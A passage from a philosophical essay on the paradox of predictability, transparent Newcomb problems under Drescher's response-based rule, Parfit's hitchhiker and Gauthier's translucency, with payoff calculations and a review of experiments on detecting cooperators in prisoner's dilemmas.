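Ismael gives two reasons why the forecaster fails. The first is that no part of a deterministic world could know enough to predict everything in it. In Newton's physics, an observer can never rule out one more body whose pull would change the outcome, because no collection of particular facts, however large, establishes that nothing else exists. Relativity adds another obstacle, because nothing travels faster than light. If a flash goes off 200,000 kilometres away at the moment of the forecast, its light reaches the box in less than a second. It could therefore affect whether the lamp lights one second after the forecast, but the forecaster could not have seen it before making the forecast.

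The second reason is that the forecast is one of the causes of what it predicts. To predict which lamp will light, the forecaster first has to know what it will announce, but settling on an announcement changes which lamp will light. Ismael calls this interference. It would remain even if the forecaster knew everything else about the world.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Dorst argues that explanations based on ignorance are inadequate. He sorts earlier solutions into three kinds, which deny that a predictor inside the world could know the world's complete state, know the laws, or calculate their consequences. He objects that the predictor could, by luck, correctly guess the state and the laws. If it then calculated correctly, its forecast ought to be true, yet the box would still make it false.

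Dorst imagines Avi, who has guessed the past state of the universe and its laws, and her envious colleague Trey, who plans to calculate from her guess which lamp a box will light and feed the answer into the box. If he succeeds, Avi's guess must have been wrong, and revising it will not help her. It is odd that she should lose confidence in a guess about the past on hearing what Trey intends to do in the future.

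Dorst's explanation revives *Humeanism*, a view that Ismael held in 2016 and later gave up. On this view, laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens rather than making it happen. The events they summarise include Avi's guess, Trey's announcement and the lighting of the lamp. The laws therefore depend partly on what happens after Avi guesses, and Trey's box ensures that they turn out not to be the ones she guessed. The explanation works only if the future does not yet exist, since otherwise the summary would already be settled when Avi made her guess. Dorst acknowledges that this conception of time looks incompatible with some of the best physical theories.

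That is a lot to accept in order to explain a lamp box, and it may be unnecessary. In a deterministic world, the past state that Avi is trying to guess already settles what she will guess and whether Trey will carry out his plan. No past state could lead both to a correct guess and to Trey's success, because the box would then have to both light the lamp he announced and not light it. Avi can guess correctly only in worlds where Trey loses interest, miscalculates or builds a faulty box. Dorst would reply that this restates the impossibility without explaining it, though he concedes that an explanation is desirable and not strictly required. His example of a lucky guesser does show that ignorance cannot be the only reason the announced forecast fails.

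### The halting problem

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to a theorem of Alan Turing's. Takács (2025) presents and endorses Gijsbers's argument in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt or run for ever. His proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose there is such a program, and call it H.

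1. Write a second program, D. When someone gives D the text of a program, D uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it ran on its own text.
2. If H answers "it halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it runs for ever", D halts.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D halts, D runs for ever. If H answers that D runs for ever, D halts.

H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. D defeats H the way the lamp box defeats the forecaster, except that D gets the forecast by running H. Gijsbers concludes that an external observer is no better off than an embedded one. If the observer reaches its forecasts by a procedure that a system inside the world could also carry out, that system can run the procedure on itself and do the opposite, even if the observer never reveals a forecast.

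Syrakos objects that the halting problem is about unlimited time. No general method can determine whether a program will *ever* do something, but anyone can find out what it will have done after a trillion steps by running it for that many steps. The lamp box lights a lamp at a known time, so this limit does not apply to it. Ismael, discussing a similar argument by Seth Lloyd, adds that we don't need to appeal to the limits of computation to show that someone can defy a forecast she has received.

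Gijsbers's argument is more relevant to Scriven's chooser, who has to calculate the forecast for herself, but it shows less if she has a deadline. Suppose a forecasting program is always right about which of two lamps any machine will have lit by noon. If a machine could run this program on itself and finish in time to light the other lamp, the program would be wrong, so no machine can. The diagonal argument then shows only that the forecast takes too long for the chooser to calculate by the deadline. A predictor with a faster computer could still have it ready before noon, which is the possibility that Lewis and Richardson accused Scriven of overlooking.

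### Whether determinism is at fault

Takács and Syrakos discuss almost the same device and draw opposite conclusions. In Takács's version, an all-knowing computer must predict whether a red or a blue bulb will be lit at noon by pressing the matching button at 11:59. A simple circuit called the "Negator" detects which button the computer pressed and lights the other bulb. Takács takes "scientific determinism" to mean that a predictor inside the world could in principle calculate every event in advance. Because the Negator makes the computer's prediction wrong, he concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself.

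The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of determinism. If determinism means only that the past and the laws fix the future, there is no contradiction, since the past and the laws also fix which button the computer presses and which bulb lights. Scriven did not think his argument refuted determinism in this sense. He held that even if nobody could have predicted a contrary choice, one could still give an exact explanation of it afterward.

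Takács adds an argument about people who predict themselves. Peter's computer calculates what he will decide from the laws of nature and the present state of his brain, and shows him the forecast on a screen. Reading it changes the state of his brain, so the forecast may no longer hold. Reading a new forecast that allowed for this change would change his brain again, and so on. The argument shows only that a forecast can become wrong when Peter reads it. If he would make the same decision whatever the screen showed, the first forecast stays correct.

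Syrakos argues that the box has no bearing on determinism. He describes a row of dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the nearer slot, the block props up the last domino, and in the farther one it leaves room for the domino to fall. Someone who knows all this has to predict what the last domino will do, but must put the block in the nearer slot to predict that it will fall and in the farther slot to predict that it will stand. The task therefore amounts to making the domino fall while the block is propping it up, or stand while nothing is. Nobody can do that, because the dominoes obey deterministic laws.

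This seems the best account of the lamp box. It also explains why the device is contrary only relative to a code. If someone swaps the labels on the two buttons and leaves the wiring alone, pressing the button now marked "red" lights the red lamp. The machine is now a conformer, and any forecast entered into it comes true. Relabelling would not make a conformer of a human contrarian who understood the new labels because, as Syrakos points out, a person responds to what the forecast means. She would change her response to each button to keep making the forecast false.

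### Forecasts that the box cannot make false

All these accounts allow for a correct forecast that never reaches the box. In Takács's example, someone works out that Jacob will vote for the Democrats, writes it down and posts it to him, so that he opens the letter only after voting. A predictor can even make a correct sealed forecast while making a false public one. If it intends to press the red button at 11:59, it can first write "green" on a slip of paper and seal the slip in an envelope. It then presses the button, and the green lamp lights at noon, as written on the slip.

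Sealing the prediction in an envelope does not protect it if the chooser can infer it from what she knows about the predictor, as Scriven's chooser was supposed to do. A predictor avoids this problem if it can outcalculate her or if it relies on facts about her that she doesn't know it has.

A complete table of the box's responses, which is its policy, can also be correct, and anyone who knows the table and the input can deduce what the box will do. Scriven thought it uninformative to predict that a chooser will do something other than what someone has forecast. If she has 100 options, that prediction leaves 99 open. A table like this avoids the problem because it gives her exact response to each of the 100 possible forecasts.

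Reading the table aloud next to the lamp box does not make the table false, because the box responds only to its buttons. But a person who hears that she always does the opposite of what she is told might do as she is told, just to prove the speaker wrong. In that case the table was incomplete, because it left out how she responds to forecasts after hearing it. The table has to cover everything she might learn before she acts, including any part of the table that someone shows her.

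The only forecast bound to fail with the box is a forecast, entered beforehand, of which lamp will light. The forecaster may know the wiring, the laws and its own next move, and may even have the right answer sealed in an envelope. It still has to press one of the two buttons, and neither gives a correct forecast.

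## Transparent boxes when the predictor forecasts the response to a full box

In Gary Drescher's version of the transparent Newcomb problem, from his 2006 book *Good and Real*, the predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. This is a *response-based rule*, because the contents of the box depend on how the agent would respond to a specified observation. A predictor that knew her whole policy could apply the rule by looking up her response to a full box, without forecasting her actual act.

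Drescher (2009) describes the procedure in a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. The predictor runs a simulation in which the agent sees a million dollars in the second box. If the simulated agent takes only that box, the predictor puts a million dollars in the real one. If she takes both boxes, it leaves the real second box empty.

The simulation has to start from an assumed full box to avoid a regress. In the standard problem, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent and her surroundings and runs it forward faster than real time. Drescher finds this a bit implausible physically but not logically impossible, provided the simulator doesn't have to simulate itself. It doesn't have to when the box is opaque, because the agent can't see the simulation's result and the simulation can leave it out. If the box is transparent, she does see the result, so a simulation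 of what she will really do would need its own result as an input. Drescher's rule supplies a provisional result instead, so the simulated agent sees a full box whatever the simulation goes on to show.

Drescher made the rule more precise in reply to the forum reader who had objected that an agent playing tit for tat leaves the outcome undetermined. The predictor must work out what the agent's physical configuration would do if presented with the million or, if the agent is a program, what its source code returns when its input is a full box. A conformer would take one box on seeing it full, so the predictor has to fill her box. Leaving it empty would be a mistake, even though she would then take both boxes and so seem to confirm the prediction. The reader accepted that this made the problem well defined, because the predictor now runs the agent's procedure on only one input, as in the standard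 problem.

### A contrarian and an empty box

The contrarian, whom no act-based predictor can get right, causes no trouble under Drescher's rule.

1. The predictor simulates her looking at a full box, and in the simulation she takes both boxes.
2. It therefore leaves the real box empty.
3. She sees the empty box and, following her policy, takes only that one.
4. She leaves with nothing.

The predictor forecast that the agent would take both boxes if she saw that the second one was full. That was true of her even though she took the empty box. When someone objected that no predictor could satisfy the problem's conditions with such an agent, Drescher replied that those conditions "do not require the empty box to be predictive of the subject's choice".

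The agent can therefore falsify the forecast only if she sees a full box, by taking both boxes. If she sees an empty box, the forecast was about a situation she is not in, so nothing she does now can falsify it. An accurate predictor never gives the contrarian a full box, so she never gets the chance to prove it wrong. Meacham excluded her from the game, but that is unnecessary here.

### Which response the predictor reads

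A predictor need not rely on the response to a full box alone. Under an *empty-box rule*, it fills the box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it empty. Under a *strict rule*, it fills the box only if she would take just that box whether it was full or empty. If the predictor is perfect, the four policies earn the following amounts.

| Policy | Full-box rule (Drescher's) | Empty-box rule | Strict rule |
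|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conforming | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

The predictor makes no mistakes in this table, but the best policy is different in each column. Under the full-box rule, a conformer does as well as someone who always takes one box, because neither ever sees an empty box. Under the strict rule, the conformer doesn't get the million because of what she would have done with an empty box, and only the agent who always takes one box gets it.

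The empty-box rule has the oddest result, because a contrarian wins more than anyone else in the table. She would take only the second box if she saw it empty, so the predictor fills it. She then sees the million and takes both boxes. The predictor was right about her, since it forecast only her response to an empty box. Under this rule, her response to a full box does not affect whether she gets one, so she would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. Anyone who argues for leaving it behind must therefore assume that the predictor takes the response to a full box into account.

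An agent who doesn't know which rule the predictor follows could compare the policies by their average winnings. Always taking one box earns $1,000,000 under all three rules. The contrarian policy earns $1,001,000 under the empty-box rule and nothing otherwise, so its average is higher only if the chance of that rule is above 1,000,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 99.9%. The conforming policy can at best tie with always taking one box, and only if the agent is certain that she faces the full-box rule.

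### Running two simulations

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* by Dawn Drescher (2022), who is not the author of *Good and Real*, compares several ways of simulating the agent. In one of them, the predictor always runs two simulations, one with a full box and one with an empty box. If the agent takes one box in both, the predictor fills the real box, and if she takes both boxes in both, the predictor leaves it empty. Conformers and contrarians choose differently in the two simulations, so the predictor needs a default for them. If the default is an empty box, this is the strict rule. If the default is a full box, the predictor fills the box for anyone who takes one box in at least one simulation, so the conformer gets $1,000,000 and the contrarian $1,001,000.

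In another scheme, the predictor first simulates the agent seeing either a full or an empty box. If she acts as that box predicts, the predictor stops. Otherwise, it simulates her seeing the other box. This implements the act-based rule by searching for a self-consistent prediction. A conformer passes whichever test comes first, so she gets the million if the predictor starts with a full box and $1,000 if it starts with an empty one. The order of the tests therefore determines whether the predictor is generous or stingy. A contrarian fails both tests, and the predictor again has to use a default.

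*Good and Real* has its own "dual-simulation" version. According to Drescher's later summary, it involves two simulations and a random event whose outcome the agent has to deduce. Drescher argues that an agent who finds the large box empty should still give up the $1,000, for the sake of a larger reward that she would have received if the random event had turned out differently.

A simple game with these features shows how that could happen. Suppose the predictor runs both simulations and then tosses a fair coin. It applies the strict rule if the coin lands heads, and leaves the box empty regardless of the simulations if the coin lands tails. An agent who always takes one box gets the million half the time and nothing otherwise, so she averages $500,000. Conformers and agents who always take both boxes get $1,000 every time, and contrarians get nothing. When the agent who always takes one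 box sees an empty box, she can infer from her own policy that the coin landed tails.

With a perfect predictor and no coin, she would never see an empty box under any of the three rules in the table. In this game she sees an empty box half the time, and each time her policy costs her $1,000.

### A predictor that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a predictor following Drescher's rule is right 99% of the time about how an agent would respond to a full box, whatever the agent's policy. This assumption can hold for every agent, including the contrarian, whose policy would make it inconsistent under the act-based rule.

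| Policy | When the forecast is right (99%) | When it is wrong (1%) | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | full box, $1,000,000 | empty box, $0 | $990,000 |
| Always both | empty box, $1,000 | full box, $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Conforming | full box, $1,000,000 | empty box, $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Contrarian | empty box, $0 | full box, $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The conformer no longer ties with the agent who always takes one box. She averages $10 more because she takes the $1,000 when her box is empty by mistake. Her average is $990,010, the figure MacDermott and colleagues calculate for a committed one-boxer. They give $11,000 for followers of CDT and EDT.

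The conforming policy earns more on average even with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, the conformer averages *R* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,000, and an agent who always takes both boxes averages *R* × 1,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,001,000. The conformer does better whenever *R* is above about 0.50025. In the standard problem, the threshold for one-boxing is slightly higher, at 0.5005, because a one-boxer there cannot take the $1,000 after finding the opaque box empty.

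With an opaque box, a predictor that knows the agent's probabilities can always be right at least half the time. The act-based rule loses this guarantee when the agent can see the prediction, and Drescher's rule restores it. For example, an act-based predictor can be right at most 30% of the time about the agent who has a 30% chance of taking one box if she sees it full and an 80% chance if she sees it empty. Under Drescher's rule, only her response to a full box matters, so a predictor can forecast that she would take both boxes on seeing a full one and be right 70% of the time.

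### Why a prediction can depend on the policy

To explain why Drescher's rule works, MacDermott and colleagues add a second layer to their causal diagrams. The ordinary layer contains the prediction, the decision and the winnings. The second layer contains a "mechanism" for each of these variables, which determines how the variable depends on its causes in the ordinary layer. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is her policy when the problem has only one decision.

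In their diagram of Drescher's version, arrows run from the policy to the predictor's method of forecasting, and from that method to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the agent's decision, because she sees the box. The policy also has an arrow to the decision, and the prediction and the decision each have an arrow to the winnings. These arrows form no loop, unlike those for the act-based rule.

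A diagram without a loop gives an order in which to work everything out. Write π for the policy, *p* for the prediction and *d* for the decision. The probability of any combination of the three is

Pr(π, *p*, *d*) = Pr(π) × Pr(*p* | π) × Pr(*d* | *p*, π).

The first factor is how common the policy is among the players. The second is how likely the predictor is to make forecast *p* about someone with that policy, and the third is how likely such a person is to make decision *d* once she has seen the result. Someone inventing a problem can choose the three sets of probabilities independently without making the problem inconsistent.

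When the prediction and the decision depend on each other, the inventor of the problem has to specify both dependencies. These can conflict, as they do for a contrarian, who does the opposite of what is predicted.

To avoid such conflicts, MacDermott and colleagues propose as a general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on her decision. A forecast of her response to one observation is a special case, since that response is part of her decision rule. The principle covers the empty-box and strict rules as well as Drescher's. The prediction may depend on the agent's decision rule causally, logically or evidentially.

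A prediction that depends only on the agent's policy always gives a consistent story, but the predictor in that story can still always be wrong. Suppose a predictor reads a contrarian's entire policy and uses it to choose which forecast of her act to show her. The diagram has no loop, because the forecast depends only on her policy, but whichever forecast the predictor chooses will be false. For a predictor to be reliable about every possible agent, it must also be judged by whether it correctly forecast the agent's response to a full box.

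### Errors that nobody can check

Under that standard, nobody can check the forecast if the predictor leaves the box empty, because nobody sees what the agent would have done with a full one.

An observer who only compares the contents of the second box with the agent's choice will misjudge the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time in Drescher's sense. It will seem wrong every time with contrarians, who take both boxes when the second is full and one box when it is empty. It will seem right every time with conformers, who do the opposite, because they take both boxes even in the 1% of cases in which it wrongly leaves the second box empty.

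The only errors that anyone can detect directly are full boxes given to people who then take both. Someone whose box is wrongly left empty can protest that she would have left the $1,000 behind if it had been full, but a person who would have taken both could say the same. In Arbital's version of the problem, the predictor's success rate is therefore based on the players who saw a full box, all of whom took only that box. Some players who saw an empty box were indignant, but Arbital concludes that they were probably wrong about what they would have done, because the predictor was accurate in the cases that could be tested.

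Arbital's inference also requires the predictor to be about as accurate when it leaves a box empty as when it fills one. A cautious predictor can have a perfect record with full boxes and still misjudge many players whose boxes it leaves empty. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 players would take only the second box on seeing it full, and the predictor fills it for the 100 it is surest of. All 100 take only that box, so nobody sees a mistake. But 400 of the 900 players with empty boxes would have done the same if theirs had been full, so a player picked at random from those 900 has a 44% chance of having been misjudged.

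Even with that assumption, a player's confidence in herself can outweigh the predictor's record. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of player, and she had good reason to be 95% sure that she would take one box on seeing it full. After seeing an empty box, she should put the chance at

(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99),

or about 16%. If she had good reason to be 99% sure, the chance is now 50%, and if 99.9% sure, about 91%. The indignant players are probably wrong only if they had less reason to trust themselves than to trust the predictor.

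The missing evidence also matters to someone deciding which policy to adopt. She needs to know how often the predictor fills the box for people who would take one box on seeing it full (*g*) and for people who would take both (*f*). A conformer averages 1,000 + 999,000 × *g*, and an agent who always takes both averages 1,000 + 1,000,000 × *f*, so the conformer does better if *g* is more than about 1.001 times *f*. She does much better with the cautious predictor, whose *g* is 20% and *f* is zero. If the predictor fills boxes by tossing a coin, *g* and *f* are equal and the conformer does slightly worse, but this predictor too would have a perfect record if every player so far happened to be someone who leaves the $1,000 behind.

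The organisers could measure both rates by filling some boxes at random. The predictor would first seal a written forecast for every player. The organisers would then fill the boxes of a random sample of players regardless of the forecasts, watch what each player did, and open the forecasts afterwards. A player with a full box couldn't tell whether she was in the sample, so being in it would give her no reason to behave differently. The test would be expensive, and a full box would no longer prove that the predictor expected the player to take only that box. If the agent is a program, the check is much cheaper, because anyone with a copy of its code can run it with a full box as the input to see what it does.

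## Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that his car breaks down while he is driving through a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver there, a stranger, a large reward for a lift home. He can't pay yet, so he promises to pay when they arrive. He is also "transparent", meaning that he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He therefore knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can see this, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

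The traveller survives in this version, and nobody sets out to predict anything. Parfit used it as an example in an argument about the self-interest theory, according to which each person has one supremely rational aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. Parfit calls people "never self-denying" if they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. The traveller is such a person, and he does badly by the theory's own standard even though he never chooses an act that is worse for him than another he could have chosen. He loses the night because of his disposition, since the stranger would have given a lift to someone who keeps promises even at a loss. Parfit says that the theory is "indirectly self-defeating" for people who are never self-denying in this way.

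His first example of this was Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression, but who would find her work boring if she cared less. The example depends on the view that happiness makes a life go well. Someone who thinks a good life means fulfilling one's strongest desires could deny that Kate is harming herself. Parfit added the desert example for readers who hold that view.

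Parfit argues that the traveller can't simply decide, there in the desert, to keep his promise, even though deciding to would get him home, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. To decide this sincerely, he would have to believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests, and then he would no longer be the person in the story.

### How the stranger became a predictor

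Later writers raised the stakes and gave the driver a special skill. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the traveller is dying, the fare is $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky casts Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions, as the driver and makes both people perfectly selfish, so the driver won't help out of kindness and the traveller won't pay out of gratitude. The driver asks whether the traveller can honestly say she will pay once they reach town.

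A lie detector differs from a predictor because it shows only whether the traveller believes what she is saying. The driver is therefore relying on her own forecast of whether she will pay. A traveller who sincerely expects to pay but later changes her mind at the cash machine would pass even a perfect lie detector. Suppose the driver reads her belief correctly 99% of the time, she predicts her own behaviour correctly 95% of the time, and the two types of error are independent. The driver is then right about what she would do in the city about 94% of the time.

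All these writers have some way of ensuring that the traveller is right about what they would do on arrival. Parfit stipulates that the traveller would not believe he was going to pay unless it was true. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that their agents are smart enough to know what they would do. Yudkowsky's driver also asks the traveller follow-up questions, such as whether she has really thought it through, and watches her face as she answers. If the traveller is right about what she would do, the driver, who detects lies with 99% accuracy, also predicts her behaviour with 99% accuracy.

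### Why the driver can reveal the forecast

With transparent boxes, a contrarian can falsify either forecast, because she has a choice both when the second box is full and when it is empty. The traveller can choose whether to pay only if the driver picks her up. If the driver forecasts that she will not pay, the car leaves without her and she has no chance to pay, so the only forecast she can falsify is that she will pay.

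Her policy therefore specifies only what she would do on reaching the city, so there are two policies instead of four. The forecast "she will not pay" comes true under either policy, because the driver then leaves her in the desert, where she pays nothing. The forecast "she will pay" comes true only if she is a payer. Each policy has at least one self-consistent prediction, so no traveller can be a contrarian.

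This depends on her having no way to pay from the desert. If she had a banking app on her phone, a contrarian hitchhiker could send the driver $1,000 as the car pulled away, and refuse to pay if the driver took her along. Either prediction would then be false, as it is for the contrarian in transparent Newcomb.

Predicting only whether the traveller will pay is still not enough, because either prediction would come true for a traveller who would pay if rescued. A driver who predicted that nobody would pay, and so never picked anyone up, would always be right but would abandon every such traveller. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by having the driver help if and only if the driver predicts that the traveller would pay on finding herself in the city. Under this response-based rule, only one prediction is correct for each traveller.

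The rule has the same form as Drescher's rule for the boxes, and the parts correspond as follows.

| Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|
| The driver judges whether she would pay on reaching the city | The predictor judges whether she would take one box on seeing it full |
| The driver takes her to the city | The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box |
| She finds herself in the city | She sees that the second box is full |
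| She pays $1,000 | She leaves the $1,000 behind |
| She refuses to pay | She takes both boxes |
| The driver leaves her in the desert | The predictor leaves the second box empty |
| She has nothing to choose | She can still take one box or both |

Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing in Drescher's problem. The two problems differ in the last row, but this doesn't affect what the driver or predictor does, because Drescher's rule doesn't depend on how the agent would respond to an empty box. A payer corresponds to the conformer, who leaves the $1,000 only when the second box is full, and a non-payer corresponds to the agent who always takes both boxes.

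The payoffs also match those in the corresponding cases of transparent Newcomb, except that each is $1,001,000 lower. An agent who gets a lift loses $1,000 if they pay and nothing if they don't, and an agent left behind loses $1,000,000.

### How accurate the driver has to be

If the driver is right 99% of the time about both kinds of traveller, a payer's expected loss is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

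A non-payer loses $1,000,000 when the driver is right and nothing when the driver is wrong, so her expected loss is $990,000.

The driver could be much worse at this and payers would still do better. Write *R* for the driver's accuracy, *V* for what the lift is worth to the traveller and *F* for the fare. A payer's expected loss is *R* × *F* + (1 − *R*) × *V*, and a non-payer's is *R* × *V*. The payer's loss is smaller whenever

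*R* > *V* ÷ (2*V* − *F*).

If the agent's life is worth $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, the threshold is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,000, or about 50.03%, the same as for the conformer under Drescher's rule. Yudkowsky remarks that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, and by this calculation accuracy slightly above chance is enough.

The threshold is low because the fare is tiny compared with a life. But Parfit's original traveller stands to lose only a night, and he offers a large reward. If the night is as bad for him as losing $1,500 and the reward is $1,000, the stranger must be right more than 75% of the time before it is better to be a payer. As the reward approaches the value of the lift, the required accuracy approaches 100%.

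The formula also assumes that the driver is equally accurate about payers and non-payers. If not, the comparison depends on how often the driver picks up each kind, as with the boxes. If the driver picks up payers with probability *g* and non-payers with probability *f*, being a payer is better when *g* × (*V* − *F*) is greater than *f* × *V*.

### Parfit and Gauthier on whether paying is rational

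According to the self-interest theory, it is irrational for the traveller to pay once he is home. But the theory also applies to anything a person can change about himself, including his motives. If the traveller could have made himself trustworthy before he set out, and foresaw that he would need to be, failing to do so would have been irrational. Parfit accepts both conclusions. He holds that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and he calls the result "rational irrationality".

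Many people find it hard to accept that acting on a motive can be irrational when it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it. Parfit answers with a story based on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining. A robber threatens to start shooting a man's children unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. The man thinks the robber will probably kill them all either way, to leave no witnesses, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats and even torture now have no effect on him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and it would be irrational to sober up while the robber is still in the house, but the man's actions under the drug's influence are still irrational.

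The drug is a rather weak test because it takes away the man's ability to reason, which a trustworthy traveller still has. Parfit's second story avoids this weakness. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb that could destroy it, always carries out his threats, and uses them to make the other his slave. The slave convinces himself that it is always rational to ignore threats. Since both men are transparent, his master can see the change, and the slavery ends. One day the master forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless the other man hands over a coconut. The man ignores him, as he now believes he should, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the belief but not to refuse to hand over the coconut, so the benefits of believing that some kind of act is rational are not evidence that it is.

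In a note, Parfit rejects the objection that a belief in keeping promises goes on being useful, whereas the slave's belief had stopped being useful by the time he heard the threat. Being known to believe in keeping promises gets a person into agreements, but the belief is no longer good for him once he has to keep a particular promise at a loss. The traveller is in this position at his front door, since the belief has already got him home and can now only lead him to pay the reward.

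Parfit credits David Gauthier with the claim that people do better by becoming trustworthy, because others will then let them join agreements that benefit everyone. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier went further than Parfit would, arguing that if a disposition to choose is rational, the choices that express it are rational too. He thought it a mistake to judge each choice separately by how much it benefits the agent, because people who do so end up with less than people who judge their dispositions that way. On this view, the traveller who pays acts rationally.

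The coconut example is a serious problem for Gauthier's principle, and he narrowed it in a 1994 article, *Assure and Threaten*. Under the narrower version, carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent expects to do better by carrying it out than she would have done had she never adopted it. The dying traveller passes this test when she pays, because without her plan to pay she would have lost $1,000,000, and with it she loses $1,000. The man on the island fails it because ignoring threats led to his death. Had he never adopted that plan, he would still be a slave, but Parfit stipulates that the slave's life was worth living.

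The narrower principle gives plausible answers in both cases. It still needs a defence against Parfit, who can point out that the traveller already has her lift and would be $1,000 better off if she refused to pay. That defence has to explain why she should compare paying with a night in the desert that is no longer possible.

### People who are only partly readable

Parfit and Gauthier both recognize that real people are not fully transparent. Parfit points out that it may be best to seem trustworthy but remain never self-denying, breaking promises whenever one can do so in secret. He excludes this possibility by supposing that cheap and accurate lie detectors have made deception impossible, but adds that his conclusions may also apply to actual people, since everyone is transparent to some degree. Gauthier bases his argument on this partial transparency. He calls people "translucent", meaning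 that others can tell whether they are disposed to cooperate more reliably than by guessing, but not with certainty.

He asked when it pays a translucent person to be a cooperator, using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Suppose they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other nothing. Gauthier's cooperators cooperate only with people they take to be cooperators as well. Let *r* be the share of cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a defector fools a cooperator. When nobody is recognised or fooled, both players defect and get $1. A cooperator then averages

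1 + *r* × *p* − (1 − *r*) × *q*

dollars, and a defector averages 1 + 2 × *r* × *q*. Cooperators do better if *p* ÷ *q* is greater than 1 + 1 ÷ *r*. If half the population are cooperators, they have to recognise each other more than three times as often as defectors fool them. If one in ten are, it has to be more than eleven times as often.

Parfit's hitchhiker is far less demanding, because only the driver has to predict what the other person will do, and only the driver can be cheated. A traveller who is disposed to pay risks only the fare.

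### Whether strangers can tell

The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this kind of reading in 1993. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let each group talk for 30 minutes. Everyone knew they would play a prisoner's dilemma afterward, with the same payoffs as in the example above. They could make promises about how they would play, but nobody would enforce them. Each person then played against the other two and predicted what each would do. The 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

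In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined this result with those of five later experiments of the same type, including three of their own. Participants talked in groups of two to four for between 10 and 30 minutes. Overall, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for partners who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The results varied a good deal. In their own studies, the ratio was 0.90 in the first, which is no better than guessing, and 2.19 and 4.00 in the other two. The first study had the largest groups, so people may have had too little time with each partner. The calculation left out players who openly said they would defect, because everybody believes them.

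This effect is modest, but it would be enough to make being a payer better in the desert. Suppose drivers with this ability wrongly trust 60% of non-payers, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.19 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1 for payers, so drivers trust about 77% of payers. If a life is worth $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, a payer's expected loss is about $234,000 and a non-payer's is $400,000. Being a payer is better as long as the fare is less than about 22% of what the lift is worth, or about 10% if the true odds ratio is only 1.34.

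The same ability would not make cooperation the better choice in Gauthier's game. If each cooperator independently recognises another 77% of the time, two of them recognise each other about 59% of the time (*p*), while a defector fools a cooperator 60% of the time (*q*). The ratio of *p* to *q* is then about 1, but it must be above 2 for cooperation to be the better choice, even if almost everyone is a cooperator.

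Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, found no such ability when nobody knew that a game was coming. They had 105 students chat for 10 minutes in same-sex groups of three, and only then told them about the prisoner's dilemma. The students guessed correctly how a partner had treated them in 109 of 206 cases, or 53%. Chance alone would have produced 108.1 correct guesses, because most people cooperated and most guesses were of cooperation, so this result is not evidence of skill even though it exceeds the 50.03% a driver needs. The students seem to have relied on their own behaviour, since in 177 of 204 cases they expected the partner to do what they had just done themselves. Allowing for this, they were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a test for callous and manipulative traits, a mistake that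 would lead a driver to pick up the wrong travellers and that Manson and colleagues attributed to charm.

The unannounced game is a poor model of Parfit's hitchhiker, though. Yudkowsky's driver reads the traveller's knowledge of what she will do in town, and students who have not heard of a game have no such knowledge to reveal. Frank's players, by contrast, had half an hour to form an intention and try to hide it. Even so, the difference between announced and unannounced games is not consistent. Manson and colleagues cite an experiment by David DeSteno and others in which strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices in an unannounced game better than strangers who had only chatted online.

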